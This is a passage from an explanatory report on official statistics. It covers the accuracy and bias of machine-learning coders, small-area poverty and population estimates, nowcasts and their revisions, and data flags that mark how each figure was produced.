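Accuracy also drops on new data for other kinds of text. The ONS trained a mixed model on census and Labour Force Survey answers and set its thresholds to reach 95% accuracy, but the model got 90% on a COVID-19 survey, 86% on an earnings survey and 81% on a survey of graduates. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) cites a product-coding model by Montbroussous and Monziols that scored 97.4% on its test data but coded only 41.4% of spending correctly on new data from discount stores.

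*Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024), by statisticians at the Dutch and Spanish agencies, extends total survey error to trained models. The resulting framework, Total Machine Learning Error, offers a way to find where such losses arise by following two lines of possible mistakes through training, testing and application.

The measurement line covers errors in values. Both the descriptions and the expert codes in the training set can be wrong, which is why Puts and colleagues object to calling a training set "ground truth". Errors also enter when staff choose which facts to give the model and what form the model takes. The representation line covers errors in which cases are included. The population that produced the training cases may differ from the one the agency wants to describe, the list of available cases may omit some types, and the sample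 from that list may be unbalanced.

Testing seldom reveals a poor match between the training population and the population the model is applied to, because staff usually split one dataset into training and test parts that share the same gaps. A good test score then shows only that the model has learned the training population. Puts and colleagues recommend testing on cases from outside it.

An example from the American statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrates the underlying difficulty. A factory owner can ask how many bolts in a particular box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine tends to make. Official statistics are mostly about the box, meaning this country in this month. A trained model describes the machine, and if the machine changes, what the model learned from earlier boxes may no longer hold.

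Puts and colleagues concede that some errors, such as those from model assumptions, are almost impossible to quantify. An agency can use their framework as a checklist but not to calculate a margin of error.

### How coding errors bias a total

A coding mistake has little effect on a published total if other mistakes offset it. Whether they do depends on how common the category is.

Take 10,000 records, of which 10% truly belong to some category. The coder finds 85% of those and wrongly adds 2% of the rest. A table that sets the true categories against the assigned ones is called a confusion matrix:

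| | Coder says yes | Coder says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in the category | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Truly outside it | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

The coder's estimate is 10.3%, close to the true 10% because the 180 records it wrongly added nearly balance the 150 it missed. If the true share falls to 5% and the coder's error rates stay the same, it finds 425 of the 500 members and wrongly adds 190 of the 9,500 others, which gives an estimate of 6.15%. The published share therefore falls by 4.15 points when the true share falls by 5.

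In general:

reported share = 0.85 × true share + 0.02 × (1 − true share) = 0.02 + 0.83 × true share

So the published figure shows only 83% of any change in the true share. The level is right only when the true share is about 11.8%. The coder overstates smaller shares and understates larger ones. Overall accuracy does not reveal this bias, since the coder is right for 96.7% of the records in the table.

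Turning the formula around gives the correction:

true share = (reported share − 0.02) ÷ 0.83

This correction turns 10.3% back into 10% and 6.15% back into 5%. The agency gets the two error rates from a random validation sample. For many categories, it can do the same calculation by inverting the confusion matrix. But with 569 occupations there are more than 300,000 ways to miscode a job, and no affordable sample can estimate them all. In practice an agency would have to apply the correction to broad groups.

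The correction also adds noise. If experts recode 1,000 of the records, the corrected share has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is more than the 0.3 points of bias in the first figure. After the fall to 5%, the bias is 1.15 points and the standard error is about 0.6, so the correction is worth making. This is why *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) compares corrections by their mean squared error, which combines bias and noise.

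A second correction works only while the category stays about as common as it was when the correction was estimated. Of the records the coder put in the category, 82.5% belong there, as do 1.7% of the rest. Applying these percentages to the reported totals also gives 10%, with slightly less noise. After the fall to 5%, however, only 69% of the records in the category belong there. An agency that still used the old percentages would publish 6.6%, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected estimate.

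An agency that draws a fresh validation sample every period avoids this problem. The experts' codes are then measured values and the software's codes are predictions, so the result is a model-assisted estimate. However, expert coding is slow and expensive, and the agency bought the software to reduce it.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the error rates from the validation sample still hold. But these rates change over time as people use new words or the world changes, which statisticians call drift. Suppose the true share stays at 10% but the coder now finds 75% of the members instead of 85%. Its estimate is 9.3%, which the old correction lowers to 8.8%. The agency would publish a fall that never happened, and the correction would have made it larger.

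Dutch researchers trained a model to recognise innovative companies from the text of their websites. The model reproduced the results of an official survey with up to 93% accuracy, but its performance dropped fairly quickly on later copies of the same sites, a problem known as drift. A version based on a large language model stayed 86% to 87% accurate over time, but was only 72% accurate on unseen data.

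Error rates can also differ between groups. Suppose two regions each have a true share of 10%, and the coder finds 95% of the members in one and 75% in the other. The coder's national figure is 10.3%, which the correction brings back to 10%. But the same correction applied to each region separately gives 11.2% and 8.8%, although the true shares are equal. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, argue that agencies should treat fairness as a separate quality requirement and check accuracy for each group.

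Differences between occupations can be just as large. On the COVID-19 survey, the ONS model correctly identified 89% of sales and retail assistants but only 52% of book-keepers and payroll managers. The old matching tool had correctly identified 70% of the latter group.

Rare categories are the hardest to estimate. Statistics Netherlands trained a model to find online platform businesses, which make up 0.22% of Dutch businesses with a website. Half of the training examples were platforms. In one evaluation, the model's estimate was 2,991 platforms when the true number was 69. It was still 90% accurate, because almost none of the sites were platforms and it classified most of the others correctly. Adjusting its scores for the true rarity of platforms cut the estimate to 637, and combining several adjusted models cut it to 306, still more than four times the true number. The agency had earlier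 dealt with the problem by sending questionnaires to a large sample of businesses.

### What agencies tell users about machine-assigned codes

The Census Bureau's page on occupation data describes the answers as "autocoded and clerically coded" without separating the two, and the microdata do not identify which codes the software chose. In 2026 Beckhusen and colleagues showed an extract from a public file of job descriptions from the 2019 survey. The extract has columns for the written answers and the codes, but none for whether a clerk or the software chose each code.

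This is a weaker standard than the one for imputation, where analysts can usually see a flag on a filled-in value. An agency could close the gap by storing a provenance code that marks where each value came from. Without one, a researcher who sees an occupation shrink between 2024 and 2026 cannot check whether the change is limited to records that the new coder handled. The bureau has promised a methodology paper on how it built the coder and how to retrain it, but the paper will not help researchers trace individual records.

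The UK's published plans go further. In its record of Survey Assist, the ONS names the language model, explains the steps and states that nobody will review individual codes once the tool is running. It plans to tell respondents when AI has written a question, but says only that a flag showing analysts whether a code came from follow-up questions is "likely". That flag would be more useful than one for machine coding in general, which would apply to every record because software already assigns all the codes in that survey.

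When several organisations share a coding tool, the origin of a code is harder to trace. The Australian Bureau of Statistics leads an automated occupation coding service for agencies across government, described in the Australian Public Service Commission's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service*. In Spain, a business can copy a code that CodIA suggested onto an official form. If the form does not ask how the business chose the code, the suggestion enters the administrative record as the business's own answer, and Statistics Spain may later use that record as data.

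## Estimating small areas and recent periods

The American Community Survey samples more than three million addresses a year, yet it may reach only a few dozen households in a rural county. Tax and death records are nearly complete but arrive months after users want a figure. In both cases the agency has too few measured values to correct a model with the difference estimator, so it publishes a model-based estimate instead.

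### Blending a survey with a prediction

Suppose the survey finds that 24% of people in a small county are poor, with a standard error of 6 percentage points (a sampling variance of 36). A regression on tax and benefit records, fitted across all counties, predicts 18% for this one. True county rates typically differ from the regression's predictions by about 3 points, a variance of 9.

Two Census Bureau statisticians, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, published the standard way of combining two such numbers in 1979. They wanted to estimate incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 people. The Fay–Herriot model has two equations:

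direct estimate = true value + sampling error (variance ψ)

true value = prediction + local difference (variance A)

The local difference is whatever is unusual about the county and missing from the tax and benefit records. Under these assumptions the best combination is:

γ = A ÷ (A + ψ)

published estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction

Here γ, the weight on the survey estimate, is 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2. The published figure is 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 18 = 19.2%, with four-fifths of the weight on the model estimate.

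The weight depends on how much of the 6-point gap between the survey and the prediction is likely to be real. The county may be poorer than predicted, or the sample may include too many poor households by chance. Gaps like this one have a variance of 45, of which 9, or a fifth, comes from real differences between counties. The formula therefore adds a fifth of the gap, 1.2 points, to the prediction.

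The leading term of the estimate's mean squared error is γ × ψ, which is 7.2 here and gives a typical error of about 2.7 points. The typical error is 6 points for the survey alone and 3 for the prediction alone, so the survey adds little in this county. The full formula has two smaller terms, for the uncertainty in the regression coefficients and in A, and both shrink as the number of areas grows.

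With the same 24% and 18%, the result depends heavily on the size of the sample:

| County | Sampling variance | Weight on survey | Published rate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sample | 1 | 0.9 | 23.4% | 0.9 points |
| Medium sample | 9 | 0.5 | 21.0% | 2.1 points |
| Small sample | 36 | 0.2 | 19.2% | 2.7 points |
| No sample | – | 0 | 18.0% | 3.0 points |

These typical errors are averages over many counties, and the error for an unusual county can be much larger. If the true rate in the small-sample county is 24%, the published figure will average 19.2% over repeated samples, 4.8 points too low. The direct estimate would have a smaller expected error than the published figure only where the true rate is more than about 7.3 points from the prediction, which is about one county in 70 if local differences follow a normal distribution. The agency can't identify these counties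 from small samples, which is why local knowledge matters in cases like the Swiss border district.

### County poverty rates and school funding

The Census Bureau has used Fay–Herriot models for its Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates since the program began with figures for 1993, according to *Use of ACS Data to Produce SAIPE Model-Based Estimates of Poverty*. The program now covers every county every year, while single-year direct estimates from the American Community Survey are mainly available for counties with more than 65,000 people. Those counties contain about 85% of the population but make up only 26% of all counties, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimation Strategy*.

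The regression predicts the number of poor people in a county from five figures:

- the number of people on tax returns with income below the poverty line
- the number of people receiving food assistance
- the population
- the number of people on all tax returns
- the number of poor people in the 2000 census

The U.S. Census Bureau still uses the 2000 census count in its estimates for 2024, according to its *2010–2024 County-Level Estimation Details* (2025). The regression can give an old predictor less weight as it becomes less predictive, but the predictions may still be poor for counties that have changed a lot since 2000.

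The bureau then blends each prediction with the county's own survey result for that year, including results it considers too noisy to publish separately. It uses a single year of survey responses for every county, rather than pooling three or five years for small ones, because the estimates help allocate federal money and a fair allocation compares places on the same basis.

The model uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. The bureau therefore fits the equation without the counties where the survey found no poor people, then predicts figures for them. If a county's sample contains no poor children, the weight on the prediction is 1.0, so the published number of poor children there comes entirely from the model, even though the survey sampled that county.

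The last step is benchmarking, which means adjusting estimates to add up to a more reliable total. If the county figures in a state add up to 510,000 poor people and the state estimate is 500,000, the bureau multiplies every county figure by 500/510. It has already scaled the state figures to the survey's national total. Each county estimate comes with a 90% confidence interval that covers sampling and modelling error but not the uncertainty in the blending weights, which the bureau found to be negligible.

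For school districts, the bureau divides each county's estimate among its districts, using shares based on tax records and five years of survey answers. A district's figure therefore includes any error in the county's figure as well as the error in the district's share. The Department of Education uses the district figures to distribute Title I grants, the main federal funding for schools with many poor children. One type of grant, for example, goes only to districts where more than 6,500 children, or more than 15% of children, qualify, so a small error can decide whether a district near the cut-off gets the grant.

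Congress has also directed money to "persistent poverty counties", which have had poverty rates of at least 20% for 30 years or more. For recent years, the government can use either the modelled estimates or the survey's direct ones. The Congressional Research Service (2020) pointed out that this choice changes which counties are on the list, and so does the way officials round the rates. The county in the example above would pass at 24% and fail at 19.2%. A county at 19.6% passes if officials round to whole numbers and fails if they keep the decimal.

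The modelled figures are still the better basis for distributing money. With a standard error of 6 points, the direct estimate for a small county would typically move by more than 8 points from one year to the next even if nothing had changed, and the county's funding would move with it. Using modelled figures disadvantages the few counties that the model fits poorly, and they have no obvious way to prove that their estimates are wrong.

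### Counting people from satellite images

County poverty models start from a good national survey. In countries without a recent census, a model may have to estimate the national population total as well.

Papua New Guinea's 2011 census counted 7,275,324 people, but many experts regard that census as a failure. The country had no official population figure for 2020, and other sources usually put the population at 8 to 9 million, according to *Estimating the population of Papua New Guinea in 2020* (2023). In December 2022 an Australian newspaper reported a leaked United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) study that put the population at about 17 million. The official figure was 9.4 million, according to International IDEA's *Population mystery raises governance questions* (2022). Prime Minister James Marape called the study "an assumption" and suggested the population was 9 to 11 million.

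The difference mattered politically. On the study's figures, annual income per person would fall from 7,110 kina to 3,896, according to The National's *Leaked report of PNG population an assumption, says Marape*. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questioned the 17 million estimate because it implied growth of 5.5% a year since 2000, against 3.1% in the disputed 2011 census, and because satellite methods work poorly in a country where 92 of the 96 districts are rural. The government never released the study, so outsiders couldn't check its method.

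In July 2023 the government and UNFPA published a revised total of 11,781,559 for 2021. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, produced it with the country's statistical office in four steps:

1. The team collected recent headcounts for small areas called census units. Most came from a charity that registers households before it hands out mosquito nets, and the rest from a listing of urban buildings. Together they covered 16,903 of the 32,100 units.
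2. A neural network marked the buildings in satellite images of the whole country.
3. A statistical model learned how the number of people per building varies with features such as slope and distance to a market.
4. The team multiplied predicted people per building by buildings in the other 15,197 units.

Forest cover can distort population estimates that rely on satellite counts of buildings. Suppose a village of 500 people has 100 houses, and trees hide half of them. The model would estimate ten people per house, when the real number is five. Applied to an open area with 200 visible houses, it would predict 2,000 people instead of 1,000. In *Small area population estimation from health intervention campaign surveys*, Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues describe a case along the Sepik river, where the net survey recorded 891 people but the satellite images showed few buildings.

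The team therefore added a correction that predicted how many buildings each unit should have, using rainfall, roads, night-time lights and other mapped features, before estimating people per building. Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys*, report that the uncorrected model gave higher totals in most provinces. Hidden buildings might also explain part of the 17 million, but nobody can confirm this without the unpublished study.

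The corrected model gives a 95% interval of 11.64 to 12.03 million, which is narrow for a country where nearly half the units had no headcount. The interval does not include uncertainty in the corrected building numbers. It also covers only random error, and WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023) says that systematic biases most likely remain. For example, the model does not account explicitly for migration.

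The final figure from Papua New Guinea's 2024 census was 10,185,363, according to the National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025). The table compares it with the regional figures in the office's earlier booklet, *National Population Estimate 2021*.

| Region | Modelled, 2021 | Census, 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | 4.57 million | 3.63 million | −20% |
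| Islands | 1.76 million | 1.48 million | −16% |
| Momase | 3.04 million | 2.75 million | −9% |
| Southern | 2.41 million | 2.32 million | −4% |
| Whole country | 11.78 million | 10.19 million | −14% |

The real gap is larger because the census came three years later. If the modelled population had grown by 2.6% a year, the rate the statistical office gives for 2011 to 2024, it would have reached about 12.7 million by the census, a quarter more than the census count.

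The model's estimate could be too high, or the census count too low. The count started in June and finished in October, more than three months past the deadline, and census staff asked only six questions. RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025) quotes the academic Michael Kabuni as arguing that the census failed to meet United Nations standards. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Mapping the Unseen*, written before the results came out, the researcher Bradley Dare said the census had very probably failed.

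The census is good enough to rule out the highest estimate, 17 million, which would mean that census staff missed at least two in five people. The revised estimate would mean they missed about one in five, which would be a very poor count but is possible in a mountainous country with few roads. The regional differences don't show whether the census or the model is right, because both could easily be least accurate in the Highlands.

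The statistical office had said in the 2021 booklet that the estimate did not replace a census. But two months after publishing the estimate, the office used it as the starting point for its *Population Projections 2024-2050* (2023), in which the population reaches 20 million by 2045. If the census is right, those projections start well over a million people too high.

### Months that have only just ended

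Figures for recent periods have a similar problem, but the missing measurements eventually arrive, so an agency can find out how wrong its first estimate was.

The US employer survey needs its birth–death model partly because new firms enter the sample late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics draws the sample from tax records, which reach the sampling list 7 to 9 months after the month they describe. Recruiting a new firm takes at least a year in total, according to *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, a paper by bureau staff members Manning and Mance. The survey also needs the model because closed firms rarely report that they have closed.

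The bureau deals with the two problems together. It first leaves out firms that have stopped reporting, in effect assuming that their employment changed at the same rate as everyone else's. The estimate therefore still includes jobs at firms that have closed, and these stand in for jobs at new firms that the survey can't see. This works fairly well because openings and closings usually almost cancel out. The birth–death model forecasts the remaining difference from several years of tax records.

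Suppose closing firms cut 200,000 jobs in a month, new firms add 230,000, and employment at all other firms stays the same. Leaving the closed firms out of the estimate omits a loss of 200,000 jobs, and this omission makes up for not counting 200,000 of the jobs at new firms. The model has to add the other 30,000.

The forecast is least reliable when the economy changes direction, because the past pattern of openings and closings no longer holds. Since the January 2026 figures, the bureau has also used each month's survey responses in the forecast so that it can reflect such changes sooner.

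When the bureau makes its annual adjustment to the tax records, it corrects the estimate for March and spreads the difference fairly evenly over the previous twelve months, as Berger (2026), in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, describes. Baker (2026), in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, lists the recent revisions:

| Year to | Revision to the number of jobs | Average per month |
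|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −598,000 | −50,000 |
| March 2025 | −898,000 | −75,000 |
| March 2026 (preliminary) | −79,000 | −7,000 |

A revision of 898,000 is only about 0.6% of all jobs, but most readers look at the monthly change. Spread over a year, the revision is about 75,000 jobs a month, which can turn apparently steady growth into very little. These revisions include sampling error and the effect of firms that did not respond, as well as the error of the birth–death model. The 2026 revision is provisional and may change before the bureau settles it in February 2027, as the March 2024 revision did after the bureau first put it at −818,000.

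Overdose deaths are slow to count because medical examiners often need weeks or months for toxicology tests, and until then the death certificate gives the cause as pending. Each month, the National Center for Health Statistics, the US agency that compiles death records, publishes two totals for a 12-month period that ended about four months earlier. The reported count is the number of overdose deaths in the records received so far. The predicted count is higher, to allow for incomplete records, and is based on how much past counts grew when a similar share of deaths was still under investigation.

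If a state has reported 1,000 overdose deaths, for example, and past counts with a similar share of pending cases ended up 4% higher, the predicted count is 1,040. The reported count nearly always rises later. The center's own releases make it possible to compare the first predicted total for each calendar year, published the following May, with the final one:

| Year | First predicted total | Final total | Prediction too high by |
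|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 107,622 | 106,699 | 0.9% |
| 2022 | 109,680 | 107,941 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 107,543 | 105,007 | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 80,391 | 79,384 | 1.3% |

The predictions were close, and they showed the steep fall in 2024 long before the final data did. All four were slightly too high, partly because the early series, unlike the final totals, includes foreign residents who died in the United States.

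The two series also differ in how easily a reader can see the model's contribution. For overdose deaths, it is the difference between the two published numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes the monthly output of the birth–death model, but on a separate page and without seasonal adjustment, so a reader can't simply subtract it from the headline job figure.

### Checking estimates

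The most direct test is to withhold some measured values and see how well the model predicts them. Nnanatu and colleagues split the surveyed census units at random into five parts, trained the model on four and predicted the fifth. Their average error in people per building fell from 0.67 to 0.007 when they corrected for hidden buildings. That drop overstates the improvement, because the correction changes the number of buildings and therefore the scale of the error. The correlation between predicted and observed density, which does not depend on scale, was practically the same for both models, at 0.86 and 0.87.

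A random split is also an easy test, because most hidden units have surveyed neighbors whose data the model can use. Unsurveyed units are often too remote or expensive to reach, so hiding whole districts would come closer to the real task. To test county poverty estimates, an agency can take a large county's survey responses, draw a sample as small as a rural county's, and compare the resulting estimate with the one from all the responses. But large counties may differ from small ones in ways that affect the model.

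Benchmarking checks the model as well as correcting its estimates. If a state's county estimates have to be scaled by 0.98, the model's total for the state was about 2% too high, and a factor that drifts away from 1 over several years is a warning. Benchmarking cannot reveal errors that cancel out. If a model overestimates the number of poor people by 5,000 in one county and underestimates it by 5,000 in another, the state total is still right.

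A later census can test the estimates for every area at once, if it is more accurate than the model. Papua New Guinea is an example of why that condition matters. A large gap between census and model is hard to interpret without a follow-up survey, which recounts a random sample of areas to estimate how many people the census missed. This kind of comparison is no longer possible for US county poverty. The 2000 census was the last to ask a sample of households about their income, and the American Community Survey, which replaced those questions, is itself an input to the model.

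Revision analysis compares first estimates with later ones over many periods. The average revision shows whether early figures tend to be too high or too low, and the average size, ignoring the sign, shows how far a new figure is likely to move. Good early estimates have small, unpredictable revisions. The overdose predictions were revised downward every time, by about 1,550 deaths on average, so the center could in principle lower its adjustment, though four years is a short record. The job figures have also been too high several years in a row, but the next revision is still hard to guess. The day before the bureau announced the −79,000, Berger thought an upward revision was more likely.

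A small revision does not prove that a figure is accurate, because the first and final numbers can share the same error. For example, if medical examiners wrongly record some overdoses as heart attacks, both counts of overdose deaths can be too low even when they agree.

Prequential evaluation makes this routine. The statistician Philip Dawid coined the term in the 1980s from "predictive" and "sequential". The agency stores each estimate and its interval on the day of release, then scores the stored estimate when the reference figure arrives. Over 20 releases, about 18 of the 90% intervals should contain the later figure. If only 12 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the agency should widen its intervals or repair the model.

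The stored versions matter because rerunning today's model on old months uses data that have since been corrected, which makes the model look better than it was when people relied on it. Regular scoring also catches drift, but slowly, because the reference for a job estimate takes most of a year to arrive. When the agency changes its model, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did in 2026, the old model's record becomes less useful for judging the new one.

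All of these checks need a trustworthy figure to compare against. No accurate single-year poverty rate will ever exist for a US county of 2,000 people, and no accurate figure will ever exist for the October 2025 rents. The agency can check the method where it has good data and assume that it works as well elsewhere, but it cannot test that assumption.

A statistical agency can also change the model and see how far the estimate moves. WorldPop did this by estimating Papua New Guinea's population with and without the satellite data on buildings. If the estimates are far apart, the choice of model matters and users should know it. If they are close, the data may still be wrong. Both versions relied mostly on headcounts from a campaign that gave out free mosquito nets, and if families overstated their size to get more nets, both versions would be too high.

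## Flags on individual figures

In a spreadsheet, a county poverty rate of 19.2% looks the same whether it came from a survey or mostly from a regression. An agency can show the difference by attaching a flag to the cell. International bodies share a list of flags through Statistical Data and Metadata Exchange (SDMX), a standard for sending statistics between computer systems. Seven organisations sponsor SDMX, including the World Bank and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The UN Statistical Commission endorsed it in 2008, according to the UN's *Guidelines for the Global Data Structure Definition for Sustainable Development Goals Indicators* (2021).

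### The SDMX codes

SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) has 23 codes in its current version, 2.3, which dates from November 2025. Several deal with blank cells, such as Q for a figure that an agency has suppressed. These are the ones that matter most for modelled figures:

| Code | Name | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal value | The agency has nothing special to report |
| E | Estimated value | The agency sending the data estimated the figure |
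| I | Value imputed by a receiving agency | The agency receiving the data filled a gap |
| F | Forecast value | The figure refers to the future |
| G | Experimental value | Definitions or collection methods are still under development |
| P | Provisional value | The agency used its standard method and almost certainly expects a revision |
| U | Low reliability | The figure exists, but its quality is low |
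| _U | Unknown | The figure has no available status |
| X | Status unavailable from external organisation | An outside body supplied the figure without a status |

The codes E and I can describe the same calculation, depending on who does it. A missing quarter is coded E if a national office estimates it and sends the result to Eurostat, and I if the office sends nothing and Eurostat works out the same number in the same way. SDMX revised the code list in 2019 to make this difference clearer.

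Under these definitions, the first estimate of each month's US job count would be flagged P, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses its standard method and knows it will revise the result. The modelled population of Papua New Guinea would be flagged E. The US unemployment rate would probably be flagged A, although the Census Bureau imputes some of the survey answers and uses a model to adjust the weights.

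### One letter for method and quality

The description of E covers figures produced by an estimation method, early figures based on limited data, experimental figures from a pilot, and low-quality figures. It therefore overlaps with G and U, so a user who sees an E can't tell whether the agency is describing its method or giving a warning. SDMX acknowledges that its codes are "heterogeneous" and keeps them in one list for practical and historical reasons.

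This overlap can make the more accurate of two figures look less reliable. In the small county with the 19.2% rate, the modelled rate had a typical error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the survey result alone. The agency would flag the modelled rate as E. If it published the survey result without a warning, that figure would count as "normal", and a cautious reader might prefer it.

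E also doesn't indicate the technique, since a figure gets the same letter whether it comes from a hot deck, a carried-forward price, a regression or a neural network. A figure marked I may not come from a model at all. Under SDMX, that code is for any figure a receiving agency publishes from outside the sender's official reporting, which would seem to include a university's survey result.

The list has no obvious flag for machine-coded data. When a language model assigns occupation codes and the agency adds them up, the agency treats the total as an ordinary survey result, so it would normally flag it A. The 2025 revision added _U, X and a flag for totals that leave out a subcategory, but none for machine learning.

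Another weakness is that SDMX allows users to assume code A (normal) when a figure has no code in a database where the status field is optional. A modelled figure that was never flagged can therefore pass as normal. The new codes _U and X let a database record that the status is unknown, but SDMX's *Version 2.3 of CL_OBS_STATUS Released*, which announced them, also restated the old default. So one database could record an unflagged figure as "unknown" while another records the same figure as "normal". Making _U the default would be safer, because an empty field is no evidence that a figure is sound.

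### Separate lists and separate fields

Eurostat kept all its flags in one list until January 2025, when it moved the confidentiality flags to a separate list, which brought its practice closer to SDMX's. The remaining list still mixes flags for method, such as *e* for an estimate, with flags for quality, such as *u* for low reliability.

Eurostat replaced *s*, its code for a Eurostat estimate, with *i*, which covers values that Eurostat or any other receiving agency worked out. The new code is therefore less specific about who produced the figure. The codes are also now case-sensitive, so software that ignores case would confuse *p*, which means provisional, with *P*, which marks information under a non-statistical secrecy agreement.

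The UN's database for the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that its members set in 2015 for the year 2030, uses two fields. One holds the SDMX status. The other holds the "nature" of the figure, which records where it came from. The categories include:

- country data
- country data that an international agency adjusted
- estimates by an international agency
- modelled data
- global monitoring data, which an agency regularly produces from country data

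The UN's separate fields for status and nature are a better design than a single letter, because a figure can be both modelled and reliable. However, the nature field is optional, while the status field is mandatory. The UN also provides optional fields for a lower bound, an upper bound and a comment on how the agency calculated the value.

Agencies have also struggled to apply the categories. Development Initiatives, a research organisation, reported in *Is the SDG monitoring framework broken?* (2023) that the system had confused some of the international agencies that supply the data, leading them to enter the wrong natures. For one series on food insecurity, 43 African countries had four different natures in a single year, including "country adjusted plus global reporting data", which combines two categories that are already hard to tell apart. The UN's approach therefore needs categories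 that don't overlap, as well as a second field.

### Flags that record the method

Flags in US census microdata are more specific because each applies to one person's answer to one question. IPUMS USA distributes census files to researchers, and its *Person Data Quality Flags Variables* lists separate flags in the 2022 American Community Survey for difficulties with hearing, vision, walking and self-care. A researcher can remove imputed answers about hearing and keep the same people's reported answers about vision.

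The Census Bureau distinguishes two kinds of imputation. In "assignment", one answer implies another, as when the bureau uses a first name to fill in a missing sex. In "allocation", it uses a statistical procedure such as a hot deck. The flag on income used to show a similar distinction, according to IPUMS USA:

| Data | Codes for changed values |
|---|---|
| 1970 census | Allocated, method not specified |
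| 1980 census | Original entry out of range (some variables only); logical edit; hot deck |
| 1990 census | Logical edit; allocated, method not specified |
| 2000 census and American Community Survey | Allocated, method not specified |

A researcher using the 1980 file can drop the hot-deck incomes and keep those that follow logically from other answers. With a recent file, the researcher must keep or drop all the changed values together.

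A flag can also record why an agency replaced an answer. One census file that IPUMS USA distributes has 2,532 values that replaced illegible entries, 1,670 that replaced entries the Census Bureau's checks had rejected, and 619 that filled blanks. Another 44 entries failed the checks but stayed in the file because the bureau found no acceptable replacement.

IPUMS USA's *Occupation (Census) Allocation Flag* marks 262,253 occupation values as allocated among about 2.8 million records from the 2000 census, or 9%. The share among workers is probably higher, because 2.8 million is about 1% of the whole US population, which suggests that the records include children.

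The Toxics Release Inventory, a US register of chemical pollution, has one of the clearest sets of method codes. Factories and other facilities report each year how much of each listed chemical they released. The law doesn't require them to take extra measurements for the register, so many of the figures are calculations. In EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency requires a "basis of estimate" code for each one:

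| Code | Basis |
|---|---|
| M1 | Continuous monitoring |
| M2 | Periodic or random monitoring |
| C | Mass balance, which compares the amounts entering and leaving the equipment |
| E1 | Published emission factor, such as an average release per ton processed |
| E2 | Emission factor specific to the site |
| O | Other, such as an engineering calculation or judgment |

The codes distinguish measured figures from calculated ones, and E1 and E2 distinguish a general average from one that accounts for local conditions. Statistical agencies could make a similar distinction for machine learning estimates, since a model often does much worse on data unlike its training data.

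The facility picks the code for the method that accounts for the largest part of the figure, so the code can mislead. Suppose a facility releases 10,000 pounds of a chemical from its chimneys and works out 4,000 pounds from periodic tests, 3,000 by mass balance and 3,000 from published factors. The code is M2, for monitoring, although the facility calculated the other 6,000 pounds without measuring the emissions.

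For most chemicals, a facility can also report a release below 1,000 pounds as a range. Some public data tools then display the midpoint, so a range of 11 to 499 pounds appears as 250 even though nobody estimated that figure.

More detailed lists also have drawbacks. *Flags (for obsStatus)* (2014), the European environmental network Eionet's copy of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's flags, has 62 entries. They include separate codes for imputation, trend data and cross entropy, a technique for making incomplete figures fit known totals. One of them, "Computer calculated data", would now fit almost any figure.

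Readers need the list a code comes from to interpret it. C, for example, means country data in the UN database, confidential at Eurostat, and mass balance in the Toxics Release Inventory.

### From national office to data portal

Some publishers put the marker in the name of the series. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency, produces unemployment rates for most countries and fills gaps with models. The World Bank republishes them as *Unemployment, total (% of total labor force) (modeled ILO estimate)*. If a country ran no labor force survey in some year, its unemployment rate for that year changes its marking along the way:

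| Step | Figure | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| National office | None | None |
| ILO | Imputed rate | I, if it follows the SDMX list |
| World Bank | Same rate | "modeled ILO estimate" in the series title |
| Our World in Data, a data website | Same rate | Display name "Unemployment rate", source "ILO" |

The last row comes from the data file for Our World in Data's *Unemployment, total (% of total labor force) (modeled ILO estimate)* (2026). The file still includes the full title, and the accompanying text explains that the ILO combines reported and modelled figures, but the display name doesn't show this.

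A marker in the title is harder to lose than a separate code, because anyone who copies the series needs a name for it. But the "modeled" title covers every value, so it doesn't show which rates a country measured in its own survey and which the ILO imputed. This matters because the World Bank warns in its note to the series that imputed values are highly uncertain and that nobody should use them to compare or rank countries.

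Our World in Data had to infer which of the ILO's unemployment figures were projections. For *Availability of unemployment estimates by source* (2026), its staff compared the ILO series with countries' own estimates for each year and counted two rates as matching if they differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Most countries' rates matched in most past years. Far fewer matched in the latest years, which showed that the ILO series had become a projection, so the staff dropped those years. A mismatch doesn't always indicate a projection, because the ILO also adjusts national figures to a common definition. A flag on each value would have made the comparison unnecessary.

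When a national office does have a figure, the international one can still differ. Development Initiatives compared Malaysia's own under-five mortality rates with those in the UN database, as both stood in April 2022:

| Year | Malaysia's statistics office | UN database |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 2019 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 8.6 |

Child mortality fell by more than a fifth according to the national figures but rose slightly according to the UN's. The UN's guidelines normally classify national figures as "country data", while the UN database classed its own figures, which came from the children's agency UNICEF, as estimates. Users can see from these labels that the two figures have different origins, but not which is right. An estimate may be more accurate than a national count if, for example, a register misses some deaths.

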